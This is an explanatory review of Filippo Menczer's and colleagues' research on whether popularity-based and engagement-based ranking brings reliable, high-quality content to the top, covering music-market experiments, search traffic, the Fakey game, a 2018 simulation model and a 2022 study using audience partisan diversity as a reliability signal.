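# Filippo Menczer on popularity bias and news quality in ranking algorithms

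## Why platforms rank by popularity, and how popularity affects choices

Filippo Menczer is a computer scientist at Indiana University, where he directs a research centre called the Observatory on Social Media. He describes his group's work on his web page as analysing and modelling the spread of information and misinformation, and countering the manipulation of social media. For about twenty years he has returned to the question of whether algorithms that rank popular things first also bring good content to the top.

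*Popularity*, in this research, is the number of times people have already chosen an item. *Engagement* means the reactions a platform records, such as clicks, likes, comments and shares. Both algorithms and people can have a *popularity bias*, a tendency to favour items that many others have already chosen. For example, a person with this bias might pick the busier of two restaurants. *Engagement-based ranking* orders content by the engagement it has received or that the platform predicts it will receive. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, contrasts such a feed with one that shows the newest posts first, usually called a reverse-chronological feed.

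Popularity and predicted engagement overlap, but they can differ. A post with six likes can still top one user's feed if the platform predicts that the user will reply to it. Most of the experiments below use a simpler measure, a public count, so their results apply to personalised feeds only to the extent that past engagement drives the predictions.

### Choosing, valuing and reliability

A click records that someone opened an article, but not whether they were glad they did, let alone whether the article was true.

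Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured the gap between clicking and being glad. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). For each one they collected the ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, and then asked, tweet by tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. The algorithm's picks came out ahead by 0.06 standard deviations, which is very little. On political tweets they came out behind, by 0.18. So on politics, going by what users themselves said, the algorithm did worse than the clock. (The sample leaned 78% Democratic, well above Twitter's user base at large.)

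A more recent study supports this finding. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users on a standard scale of 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that matched them. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), the researchers explain that people react to what provokes them, and the platform treats those reactions as a sign that they want more.

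Asking people what they want to see would fix a different problem from unreliable news. *News reliability* means how far a source meets journalistic standards, and people can sincerely want content that falls short of them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by users' stated wishes, partisanship and hostility fell, but almost entirely because tweets from the other political side dropped out, along with attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The study didn't measure accuracy, and nothing in that pattern suggests that accuracy would have improved.

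Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what young American adults engaged with in a mock feed with what they said they wanted. The researchers graded the posts using reliability ratings from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites. Participants said they wanted high-quality content but often engaged with posts from low-rated sources. The study had only 20 participants, and the researchers deliberately excluded four people who showed no gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with. The study therefore helps explain how people experience the gap, but it can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

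### Why popularity might work anyway

There are good reasons to rank by popularity. Quality is hard to define and judge, whereas download counts and follower numbers already exist, are easy to collect, and work the same way for songs, scientific papers and videos. Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh, Menczer and Flammini (2018), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, trace the hope behind such rankings to the *wisdom of the crowd*, the idea that the pooled judgement of many people is better than most of their individual judgements.

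If each person is slightly more likely to pick a good item than a bad one, good items pull ahead over thousands of choices. One listener may pick a weak song because of its title, and another may skip a strong one because they're tired, but these accidents mostly cancel out. The lead makes good items more visible, so people who come later don't have to search for them. Copying can even be rational, because an investor who sees others buying a stock learns something about what those buyers know.

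The argument depends on two conditions. First, people have to judge independently, because their errors cancel out only if they're unrelated. If many people like a post because others already have, 1,000 likes represent far fewer than 1,000 independent judgements. Second, each like or review has to come from a real person who meant it. Fake reviews, social bots (automated accounts that pose as people) and astroturfing (organised campaigns disguised as spontaneous support) violate this condition.

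Of the two conditions, independence is harder for platforms to maintain. Dishonest signals come from bad actors, whom a platform can in principle catch. But even sincere users stop choosing independently when the platform shows them what other people chose. The 2018 model is about how much copying can occur in a market before quality suffers.

### What visible counts did to a music market

The best-known test of the independence condition is *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers built a website where 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a site popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

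The site assigned each visitor at random. A fifth saw only band names and song titles. The rest went into one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with all counts at zero and ran independently. In real life a hit song has one history, and nobody can rerun it to find out whether it would have been a hit again. Here the researchers had eight histories with the same songs and the same kind of audience. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who couldn't see anyone else's choices.

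The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order, and visitors to the eight worlds also saw download counts beside the songs. In the second, visitors to those worlds saw the songs in a single column, sorted from most to least downloaded.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which here is the average gap in market share between two songs, scaled so that 0 means all songs did equally well and 1 means complete inequality. In both versions, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group that chose blind, and the ranked version was more unequal than the grid. They measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in each song's market share between every pair of worlds. Unpredictability was also higher than in the blind group, and higher in the ranked version than in the grid. Quality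 still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but a song in between could get almost any result.

Early luck lasted because a few choices were enough to create a lead. By the totals in Salganik and colleagues' supplement, visitors to the grid version's eight worlds made 6,626 downloads, or about 17 per song per world. Near the start, a song with three downloads might be ahead of a song with none only because of who turned up first. Later visitors saw the lead and were more likely to try that song, and some of them downloaded it. Half of all participants listened to no more than one song, so a song that missed out early was mostly going unheard rather than being heard and rejected.

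Random assignment makes the comparison within each version reliable, but comparing the two versions is less reliable because the layout and the participants changed along with the sorting. Participants were 36% female in the grid version and 74% female in the ranked one, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The ranked version is closer to what a platform does, but it can't separate the effect of seeing a big number from the effect of being at the top of the list.

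Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false popularity counts on the same kind of site. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, they inverted the songs' true popularity and showed participants the false counts. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole.

### Popularity bias across the web

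Everyone in a given world of the ranked music market saw the same list, whereas a search engine gives a different list for every query. Menczer's early work suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

In the mid-2000s many researchers worried about "googlearchy", a cycle in which search engines make popular pages more popular. Search engines rank pages partly by how many other pages link to them, users click on the top results, and some of those users then create new links to those pages. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues, including Menczer, estimated the size of this effect in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006). If people only followed links at random, a page's traffic would grow in proportion to the number of links pointing to it. With a search engine, a page's position in the results improves with its link-based score raised to the power 1.1,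 and clicks fall off with position to the power 1.6. Together, these imply that traffic should grow as the number of links raised to the power of about 1.8 (1.1 × 1.6), so a page with ten times the links should get some 60 times the visitors.

The researchers then estimated links and traffic for 28,164 pages. Where the data fit a power law at all, traffic grew with the number of links raised to a power of about 0.8, so pages with ten times the links had roughly six times the visitors. Traffic was therefore less concentrated than random surfing would make it, and the vicious circle would concentrate it even more than random surfing.

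Their explanation is that people search for specific things. A query about an obscure disease matches only a small set of pages, and a page that ranks low on the web as a whole can rank first in that set. When they added the real variation in the number of results per query to their model, it reproduced the traffic pattern over four orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the fit doesn't rule out other causes. Still, the finding usefully qualifies the music market result, because popularity hurt obscure items much less when people arrived with varied interests.

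Menczer returned to the question with newer data in *Quantifying Biases in Online Information Exposure* (Nikolov, Lalmas and colleagues, 2018), which analysed nearly 2.4 billion clicks by over 10.5 million users of a Yahoo browser toolbar, recorded between July 2014 and March 2015. By the measure used in 2006, popularity bias had increased, because traffic now grew in direct proportion to a site's link-based score. The growth of social media or the move to phones might explain the change, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

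To compare platforms, the researchers needed a measure that worked for one user at a time. They took the clicks a user made from a given platform, lined up the destination sites from least to most popular (judged by links), and let V(r) be the share of clicks that went to sites at or below percentile r. Popularity bias is then

B = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ V(r) dr

which is 0 if a site's popularity makes no difference to the clicks and 1 if they all go to the most popular site. Search engines had the lowest bias, in line with the 2006 result. Social media, Google News and Wikipedia came in the middle, with large differences between one social platform and another, and Facebook was among the less biased of them. Email had the highest. All of them exceeded the bias of a simulated surfer who wandered between sites along well-travelled links.

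The email result calls for some caution about the measure. An inbox doesn't rank messages by popularity, so some of the measured bias must come from people's habits rather than algorithms. Nikolov and colleagues had data on the sites people visited, but not on what the platforms had shown them. When they looked only at visits to about 3,200 news sites, popularity bias rose and most of the differences between platforms shrank. Whether that's bad depends on whether the popular news sites were reliable, and the researchers didn't examine content.

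### Engagement counts and unreliable news

Fakey, an online game that Menczer's group built, takes the reliability of news sources into account. It looks like a Facebook or Twitter feed and shows real, current news articles in rounds of ten. Five come from mainstream outlets and five from sources that news and fact-checking organisations had flagged for low credibility. Players can share an article, like it, fact-check it (which signals distrust) or skip it. They earn points for sharing or liking mainstream articles and for fact-checking those from low-credibility sources.

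The game shows one number beside each article, presented as its combined likes and shares. It generates this number at random, up to a million, with about 69% of articles showing more than 100 and about 3% more than 100,000. Because the number contains no information about the article, any effect it has on players comes from the number itself.

Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation*, analysed play by about 8,600 people who saw around 120,000 articles between May 2018 and November 2019. For low-credibility articles, the rank correlation between the displayed engagement number and the rate of liking or sharing was 0.97, where 1 means the two always rise together. The correlation with the rate of fact-checking was −0.97. For mainstream articles, the correlations were 0.66 for liking or sharing and −0.62 for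 fact-checking.

These figures are very high, but they're easy to misread because the researchers grouped articles into bands by count and averaged players' behaviour within each band, which smooths away most of the variation between people. A correlation of 0.97 means that the averages rose very steadily with the count, but it doesn't measure how much they rose. A separate player-by-player analysis compared articles with low (under 100), medium and high (100,000 or more) counts and found significant differences between every pair, so the pattern isn't just an artefact of the averaging. Even so, players on average fact-checked low-credibility articles more often than they liked or shared them.

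High counts also made players more likely to trust mainstream articles, which was the right choice in the game. So the counts seem to have made players less wary of articles in general, not just unreliable ones, and this does harm when an article is unreliable. Avram and colleagues suggest that people read a high count as many independent endorsements. If so, both conditions for a wise crowd fail together, since anyone who can fake early likes can use them to attract real ones.

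Because the numbers in Fakey were random, the game is good evidence that they influence what people do, but poor evidence of how strongly they would do so on a real feed. Half the articles came from dubious sources, which may not match anyone's actual feed, and a game about spotting fake news puts players on alert. Sharing in Fakey also has no social consequences, since no friend or colleague sees it. On a real platform, a high count might carry some information about quality, in which case trusting it would sometimes be sensible. Fakey also picked articles at random instead of ranking them by popularity, so a high count could change how a player treated an article but not whether the player saw it.

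## When popularity bias raises or lowers quality: the 2018 model

Ciampaglia and colleagues studied the effect that Fakey left out. In their 2018 model, popularity matters only because it affects an item's place in a ranking. Every item also has a known quality, so the researchers could check whether the best items rose to the top, which nobody can do directly on a real platform.

### How the model works

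The model is a market of N items, which could be songs, books or links to news articles. Each item i has an *intrinsic quality*, qᵢ, a random number between 0 and 1 that never changes. This number sets how likely people are to choose the item when they can't see its popularity. Every item starts with a popularity count of 1.

People choose one item at a time. With probability β, a choice follows popularity: the model ranks the items from most to least chosen and picks the one at rank r with probability

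P(r) = r^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + N^(−α))

With probability 1 − β, the choice follows quality instead, and the model picks item i with probability

P(i) = qᵢ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)

so an item of quality 0.8 is twice as likely to win as an item of quality 0.4. The winner's count goes up by one, the ranks adjust, and the next person chooses.

β is the strength of the popularity bias, from 0 (none) to 1 (nothing but popularity). α is the *exploration cost*. At α = 0, rank makes no difference and a popularity-based choice is a random draw. At α = 1, the top item is ten times as likely to win as the tenth, and at α = 2 it is a hundred times as likely. A high α therefore describes people who rarely look past the first few results.

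At the end of each run, the researchers measured average quality and faithfulness. *Average quality* is the mean quality of the items people chose, counting each item as often as they chose it. The formula is Σpᵢqᵢ / Σpᵢ, where pᵢ is the item's final popularity and qᵢ is its quality. *Faithfulness* is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between popularity and quality. It equals the share of item pairs that popularity puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

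Both measures are easy to work out at the extremes. With β = 0, each item's share of choices settles in proportion to its quality, so faithfulness is 1. In a large market, average quality is

∫₀¹ q² dq / ∫₀¹ q dq = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

This is higher than the catalogue's average of 1/2 because people pick good items more often. With β = 1, quality never affects a choice, so faithfulness is 0 and average quality over many runs is 1/2. In any single run with a high α, one item can take most of the choices, and chance determines whether that item is good.

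### What the simulations found

For intermediate values of β, Ciampaglia and colleagues used simulations with 1,000 items and 100 million choices, repeated 100 times for each combination of α and β.

When α was below 1, popularity bias only lowered average quality, so the best setting was β = 0, with every choice based on quality. At α = 3 the results were noisier, but popularity bias again tended to lower quality and β = 0 was again best. Around α = 1, however, average quality peaked at a β of about 0.3, with roughly three in ten choices based on popularity.

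The exact position of the peak is not very reliable. In a 2017 preprint, Ciampaglia and colleagues ran the model for only a million choices per run. In those runs, the peak came at a β of about 0.4, and a little popularity bias still helped at α = 3.

Faithfulness never improved with popularity bias. It stayed fairly high over a wide range of β, though it fell somewhat near α = 1 as β grew, and it dropped sharply to 0 at β = 1.

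### Why early mistakes last

A calculation that is not in the paper, using the formula for P(r), shows why α matters so much. Suppose 1,000 items with evenly spaced qualities are already ranked in perfect order. At α = 1, popularity-based choices would have an average quality of about 0.87, against 0.67 for quality-based choices, and 13% of them would go to the top item. Copying does better here because the ranking combines thousands of earlier choices, while one person choosing by quality still often picks something mediocre. With β = 0.3, the mixture would average 0.73, about 0.06 more than with no popularity bias. This is the largest gain possible at this setting, since a real ranking contains errors.

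At α = 0.5, popularity-based choices would have an average quality of only 0.66, even with a perfect ranking. They would be spread so widely over the list that they would do no better than quality-based choices, and any error in the ranking would make them worse.

A narrow focus on the top of the ranking works very well if the ranking is right, but it makes a mistake at the top more harmful. At α = 2, the top item takes 61% of popularity-based choices, and a perfect ranking would give an average quality above 0.99. If the best item swapped places with one of quality 0.5, the average would fall to 0.69. At α = 1, the same swap would lower the average from 0.87 to 0.80.

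The ranking is bound to contain errors at first, because all counts start equal and the first few choices are mostly luck. Whether the errors last depends on how many choices a high rank brings an item compared with high quality. At α = 2 and β = 0.6, first place brings an item about 36% of all choices and second place about 9%, while quality-based choices bring even a perfect item less than 0.1%. A mediocre item that gets to first place early will therefore widen its lead over a better one in second place.

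Ciampaglia and colleagues call this premature convergence. At β = 0.6, average quality settled early at a low level with α = 2 but kept rising with α = 1. Results also varied more from run to run when the market settled too soon, much as the eight music worlds produced different hits. By the arithmetic above, the very top items are hard to dislodge at α = 1 too. But the top ten items get only 39% of popularity-based choices there, compared with 94% at α = 2, so most of these choices still go to lower-ranked items, where quality can correct the order.

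Faithfulness can stay high while average quality falls because Kendall's tau gives every pair of items equal weight, and nearly all pairs lie outside the top ten. If the ten worst items in the market took the top ten places and the other 990 stayed in perfect order, faithfulness would still be 0.96. At α = 2, those ten items would get 94% of popularity-based choices. Average quality is the more useful measure for a platform because it reflects the items people choose.

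### What the model leaves out

In the model, intrinsic quality is whatever makes people choose an item unprompted, which is different from accuracy. A false but gripping headline can have high intrinsic quality, so popularity bias could spread less reliable news even where it raises average quality in the model. In 2022, Menczer's group used data to study whether popular news sources are reliable.

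Quality is also a single number that everyone agrees on. The people in the model are interchangeable, have no social network, and all see the same list, so the list is more like a bestseller chart than a personalised feed. Ciampaglia and colleagues argue that the ranking rule could still describe a crowd accurately even if its members chose in different ways, and they suggest adding networks and varied users to the model. In the search engine findings, people's different interests seemed to weaken popularity bias a good deal, which is a reason to take variety among users seriously.

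The model's treatment of time also makes it harder to apply to news. Items never age, no new ones arrive, and the researchers measure results only after an average of 100,000 choices per item, compared with about 17 downloads per song in the music experiment. A news story may lose its audience long before its ranking settles, in which case early luck would matter more than the final results suggest.

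The least realistic assumption may be that exploration cost applies only to popularity-based choices. Someone choosing by quality considers all 1,000 items. No large platform can offer that setting, β = 0, which is the best one in much of the model, because people can't look through millions of posts. A platform that stopped ranking by popularity would have to order posts some other way, such as by date, and the model doesn't test any alternative.

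### The retracted study on scrolling

Ciampaglia and colleagues cited data on search clicks and a preprint on how people scroll through feeds as evidence that people's choices depend on rank in roughly this way. The preprint, *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information* (2017), was by Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues, including Menczer and Flammini. It contained a separate model in which people in a network reshare posts from their feeds. To make that model realistic, the team counted how often users paused while scrolling in about 10 million sessions on Tumblr, a blogging platform. The average was about 14 pauses, with wide variation.

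*Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in June 2017 and retracted it on 7 January 2019. According to an editor's note on the PBS NewsHour report by Akpan (2017), *Study retracted*, the reasons were a software bug and a modelling discrepancy. These errors undermined the study's conclusion that low-quality information was as likely to go viral as high-quality information. Menczer told Lee, in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*, that the team had requested the retraction and that limited attention, at least in this model, didn't seem enough by itself to explain why misinformation goes viral. In a December 2018 version of the preprint, Qiu and colleagues conclude instead that high-quality information has "little advantage".

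The 2018 model depends very little on any of this. Its equations and simulations use neither the network model nor the Tumblr counts, and neither news report mentions a fault in the scrolling data. Those data only loosely supported the model anyway, because they record how far people scroll rather than which posts they choose.

### Could a platform use the result?

Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate α by measuring how the chance of engagement falls for items lower in the feed, and then tune β to maximize average quality.

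The first step is feasible but harder than it sounds. If a feed already puts the most appealing posts first, people will engage more with the top posts partly because they like them better. To isolate the effect of position, a platform would have to shuffle some posts at random. It would also find different values of α for different users, or for the same user on a train and on a sofa, and the range of α in which popularity helps is narrow. In the search engine study, clicks fell off with position at a power of 1.6, well above 1. A feed that behaved like that would be closer to the settings where the market locks in too early, though position in search results isn't quite the same as rank by overall popularity.

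Tuning β is more doubtful. In the model, β covers every reason a choice might follow popularity, including people's own habit of copying, but a platform controls only its algorithm. To lower β, it also needs a measure of quality to replace popularity, and platforms rely on popularity because they lack one. They could hide the counts and randomise the order for a sample of users, as the music experiment did, but this would only show what people choose unprompted, so a news feed tuned this way could reach the model's optimum and still be full of appealing falsehoods.

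In a 2021 article for The Conversation, Menczer described the result more simply, writing that ranking by popularity will usually do more to reduce the quality of content than to raise it. This fairly summarises most of the settings in the simulations, and the 2018 paper has a similar sentence. But it leaves out the exception near α = 1, which was the paper's main new finding, and nobody has shown that real feeds fall outside that range. The article also gives credible news and expert opinion as examples of high-quality content, whereas quality in the model has nothing to do with credibility. The result is good support for his point that algorithms can amplify early noise, but much weaker support for the idea that they favour unreliable news.

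### Later models

In the 2018 model, a person who follows popularity doesn't judge quality at all. Flammini and three other researchers changed that assumption in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto et al., 2023), and this changed the effect of α. In their model, each person inspects K items and picks the best. Popularity affects only which items they inspect, through the same r^(−α) rule. The researchers asked how large K must be to guarantee that the popularity ranking eventually matches the quality ranking exactly.

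If people inspect items at random (α = 0), comparing two is enough, although the average quality of their choices is low. With α between 0 and 1, the number they need to compare (K) grows with the catalogue. For 100 films and an α of about 0.5, people would have to inspect at least nine. Above α = 1, a small K is enough for a catalogue of any size. So Gaeta and colleagues found mild popularity bias harmful and strong bias fairly safe, as long as people compare what they see.

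To see why, suppose the best film is stuck in second place. If the bias is strong, nearly everyone compares the top two films directly and picks the better one, so it moves into first place. If the bias is mild, people mostly compare the leading film with weaker ones and pick it, while too few see the best film for it to catch up.

This conflicts with the 2018 result less than it seems to. A perfect order is a strict test, and the failures tend to involve swaps among the few best items, which hardly affect average quality. When the bias is strong enough to correct the order, one item also gets almost the whole market. The guarantee no longer holds if half or more of the people pick whatever is currently most popular, which is close to how popularity-based choices work in the 2018 model when α is high. A platform would therefore need to know whether people compare posts or just take the top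 one, as well as how far they scroll.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, drop the assumption that everyone is alike and define quality as closeness to the truth. People in their model start with different views on a factual question, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. They mostly click on news from their own side. They like or share an item only if it is close to their view, and people with extreme views do so more often. The platform ranks items by clicks plus likes and shares, and sets how much extra weight a like or share gets.

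When likes and shares get no extra weight in the ranking, what people read clusters around the truth. As the weight rises, items that appeal to readers at the extremes move up, and moderates then click on them too because they're at the top. In the simulations, the average distance between the news people read and the truth rose from 2.4 to 3.6 on the model's scale when a like or share counted for as much as 100 extra clicks. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to choose a high weight.

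This depends on extreme users engaging more, which Germano and colleagues assume on the basis of earlier research. In data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, for example, shares of political news were concentrated at the ideological extremes, but shares of sport and entertainment were not. When the researchers removed this assumption from their model, giving more weight to likes and shares reduced both misinformation and polarisation.

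## Audience diversity as a sign of reliable news: the 2022 study

In the 2018 model, quality means appeal, so the model can't show whether popular news is reliable. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, including Menczer, Ciampaglia and Flammini, studied that question using people's browsing records in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (2022). They also proposed another signal for platforms to use, *audience partisan diversity*, which is the spread of political affiliation among a source's visitors.

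### How popularity and diversity track reliability

The records came from 6,890 US residents in a YouGov survey panel, who let the company log the sites they visited during seven periods between October 2016 and March 2019. They also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat (1) through independent (4) to strong Republican (7). The researchers measured reliability with NewsGuard's November 2019 scores for 3,765 sites. NewsGuard's journalists and editors give each site up to 100 points on criteria such as accountability and financial transparency, and a site needs at least 60 to pass.

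The researchers left out sites that fewer than 30 panel members visited, and their main regressions cover 1,020 sites. The total of 6,890 participants doesn't seem to fit the paper's table, in which the seven samples add up to 19,308 people and, according to a note beneath it, overlap only slightly. Yamaya, Bhadani and colleagues (2020) gave the total as 19,298 in *Political audience diversity and news quality*, an early version of the study. It is therefore somewhat unclear how many separate people each site's audience figures are based on.

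The study found almost no relationship between a news site's popularity and its reliability. The correlation between popularity (on a logarithmic scale) and NewsGuard score was 0.03 for visitors and 0.05 for pageviews, neither significantly different from zero. Among sites with mostly Republican audiences, those with more visitors had slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.12), though that could be chance. The study measured visits to whole sites, so the result doesn't directly cover likes and shares on single posts.

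Audience diversity was a better sign of reliability. The researchers measured it mainly as variance, the average squared distance between each visitor's place on the scale and the audience's mean. Its simple correlation with reliability was 0.32, so differences in diversity account for about a tenth of the variation in reliability scores.

Part of the correlation between audience diversity and news reliability could reflect how extreme an audience is. If nearly all of a site's visitors are strong Republicans, the variance in their partisanship has to be low. Bhadani and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove what a third variable can explain. With the audience's mean partisanship held constant, the correlation was 0.38 when every visitor counted equally and 0.22 when frequent visitors counted for more. With extremity held constant (the distance of the mean from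 the scale's midpoint of 4), the figures were 0.26 and 0.15. So the spread of an audience's partisanship provides some information about reliability beyond its average.

The relationship was far stronger for sites with Republican audiences than for those with Democratic ones. Among the 237 sites whose average visitor was a Republican, one standard deviation more diversity went with a NewsGuard score 13.1 points higher. Among the 783 whose average visitor was a Democrat, the difference was 2.77 points, and it shrank to 0.68, which is indistinguishable from zero, when frequent visitors counted for more. The lowest-scoring sites cluster among those with almost entirely Republican audiences, so there is less unreliability to detect among sites with Democratic audiences. Nieman Lab's *How can you judge the quality of a news outlet?* (2022) uses the name "Wall Street Journal Effect" for the tendency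 of sites with mostly Republican readers but a good number of Democrats to score very well.

The imbalance also appears outside the United States. According to *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023), Twitter users on the political right linked to less reliable sources than users on the left in all six countries with NewsGuard scores.

### Should a divided audience beat a centrist one?

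The table uses a few invented audiences to show which kinds of audience have high variance. It also gives their entropy, an alternative measure of diversity that the researchers tested. Entropy is −Σpⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of visitors at point j of the scale, and it is highest when visitors are spread evenly over all seven points.

| Audience | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Half strong Democrats, half strong Republicans | 9 | 0.69 |
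| Even spread over the seven points | 4 | 1.95 |
| Equal numbers at points 3, 4 and 5 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Half at point 1, half at point 2 (all Democrats) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| All independents | 0 | 0 |

By variance, the divided audience scores far higher than the even one, and a site read by moderates scores almost as low as a site read only by Democrats. One argument for this ranking is that strong partisans from opposite camps agree on very little, so if both keep reading a source, political loyalty can't be the whole reason. Readership among moderates is weaker evidence because they have less to disagree about.

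But a visit doesn't necessarily mean approval, since some partisans may visit a site to be angry at it. A dry, careful news service that appeals mainly to moderates would also score poorly on this measure. The most relevant evidence is the partial correlation that holds extremity constant, and it favours a wider spread over a narrow one. It provides little evidence about whether a variance of 9 is better than 4, since the average site in the data had a variance of 4.25 and probably very few came close to 9.

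Entropy doesn't favor divided audiences, but it ignores the order of the partisan scale. An audience split between strong Democrats and strong Republicans gets the same value as one split between two kinds of Democrat. Bhadani and colleagues chose variance because it had the strongest plain correlation with reliability (0.32, against 0.20 to 0.22 for three versions of entropy). The choice looks closer in their supplement. The best version of entropy had a correlation of 0.39 against variance's 0.38 with mean partisanship held constant, and 0.31 against 0.26 with extremity held constant. Variance was clearly better only when frequent visitors counted for more, which brought entropy's correlation close to zero.

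An audience's mix also depends on how people reach a site. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) used the same kind of measure, on a scale from 0 to 10, and found an average variance of 3.59 among people who arrived through Google Search, compared with 2.92 among those who came other ways. A platform that ranked by diversity would therefore influence the signal it ranks by. If its feed showed a good source only to conservatives, the source's audience would narrow and its ranking could fall further.

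### Adding diversity to a recommender

To see what the signal would do to recommendations, the researchers added it to *collaborative filtering* (CF), a standard method that recommends to a user what similar users have favoured. The panel hadn't rated any sites, so the researchers derived a rating from each user's visits:

rating = (site's share of the user's pageviews) × log(all pageviews ÷ pageviews to the site)

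The logarithm gives less weight to sites that everyone visits. This formula, known as TF-IDF, comes from text search, where it reduces the weight of common words.

CF then predicts how a user would rate a site. It finds the ten most similar users who visited that site and calculates how far each one's rating of it was above or below that person's own average. The prediction is the user's own average plus the mean of these differences, weighted by similarity.

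The modified version, CF+D, adds a bonus that depends on the site's variance, δ:

bonus = a / (1 + e^(−(δ − t)/ψ))

This is a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to a maximum, a. The researchers set a and ψ to 1 and the midpoint t to 4.25, the average variance. The bonus is about 0.99 for the divided audience in the table, 0.44 for the even spread and 0.01 for the independents.

Whether those numbers are large depends on the ratings. Bhadani and colleagues don't report typical ratings, but their formula and traffic totals allow a rough estimate. The panel made about 133 million pageviews. For a site with 100,000 of them, the logarithm in the formula is about 7.2 (taking natural logs), so a user who makes 1% of their pageviews there gives it a rating of 0.07. Raising a site's variance from 4 to 5 adds 0.24 to its bonus, which has the same effect as increasing the site's share of the user's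 pageviews by about 3 percentage points.

If the ratings go into the formula as printed, the bonus outweighs predicted interest for all but a user's few favourite sites. CF+D would then rank sites mainly by diversity, with personal taste deciding near-ties. The researchers also tried a larger value of a and got similar results, as one would expect if the bonus was already dominant.

### What the offline test found

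The researchers randomly split the sites each user visited, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. CF and CF+D each ranked the test sites that had a NewsGuard score and at least one rating from a similar user. The researchers then compared the average NewsGuard score of the top k sites, for k from 1 to 28, with the averages from two baseline rankings. One baseline ranked the user's test sites by actual visits (adjusted by TF-IDF), and the other ranked them by popularity across the panel.

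CF+D put more reliable sites at the top than CF or either baseline. The paper shows the size of these gains only in plots. Standard CF did worse than both baselines, though for short lists the gap was within the margin of error. So ordinary personalisation, at least of this simple kind, moved people's less reliable sites up in their rankings.

The gains were largest for users who had visited the least reliable sites in the training data. They were also large for Republicans, for the most active news readers and for people whose reading leaned heavily left or right. The researchers weighted each list position in these comparisons with the rank-based choice rule from the 2018 model, at α = 1. The two algorithms sort the same sites, so CF+D can only help by moving a user's more reliable sites above the less reliable ones. Someone who reads only reliable news has little to gain, which explains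 part of the pattern.

The evidence that users would still like the results is weaker. The researchers measured *precision*, the share of an algorithm's top k sites that were also among the user's k most visited. CF+D was slightly less precise than CF, and the loss was statistically significant only for short lists. But precision must reach 100% when k equals the number of sites in the test set, so long lists are an easy test. Short lists are harder and more like the top of a feed, where people look most.

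CF was also a weak standard to match. In this test, ranking every user's sites by overall popularity predicted their visits better than either algorithm. This partly explains why platforms keep using popularity, even though it may be a poor guide to reliability.

The researchers also shuffled the bonuses among the sites 1,000 times and found that CF+D was more precise than nearly all of the shuffled rankings (p = 0.002 for the top site and 0.021 for the top ten). This is a weak test, since it shows only that the diversity bonus reduces precision less than a random bonus of the same size. In another check, closer to real forecasting, they trained the algorithms on visits before 1 November 2016 and tested them on later ones. CF+D again ranked more reliable sites higher, but the loss of precision was somewhat larger.

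### From browsing records to a feed

The test never offered anyone a site they hadn't already visited. Bhadani and colleagues point out that this is normal practice, because a person who hasn't visited a site may not know about it, so a prediction of their interest can't be scored. That is a fair defence of the accuracy figures, but it doesn't support the main hope for CF+D, which is that people who read unreliable news would come across better news and want to read it. The panel data contain no likes, shares or measures of satisfaction, and the researchers leave open whether people would engage more with reliable sources if a feed showed them more.

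NewsGuard also scores whole sites, while a feed ranks articles. The researchers reply that a rough signal is still useful and that publisher ratings are much easier to get than article ratings. This seems right for sites that publish mostly fabrications, but less convincing for a large newspaper, where a misleading opinion column would rank higher because of the sports pages and weather forecast.

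A harder problem is that the study measures reliability only by NewsGuard's scores, which conservatives dispute. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. NewsGuard is suing the Federal Trade Commission, though the case won't settle whether the scores are accurate. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which reports the lawsuit, traces the agency's campaign against the company to a conservative outlet's unhappiness with its rating.

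CF+D doesn't use NewsGuard's ratings, so a platform could adopt it without accepting the company's judgements, but the evidence that it works does depend on them. If NewsGuard marked every conservative site down by ten points, the 13.1-point result would still hold, because it compares Republican-audience sites with one another. If NewsGuard was harsher the more one-sidedly Republican a site's readers were, some of that result would be bias. Repeating the analysis with independent ratings would help distinguish these two cases, but the study doesn't include such a test.

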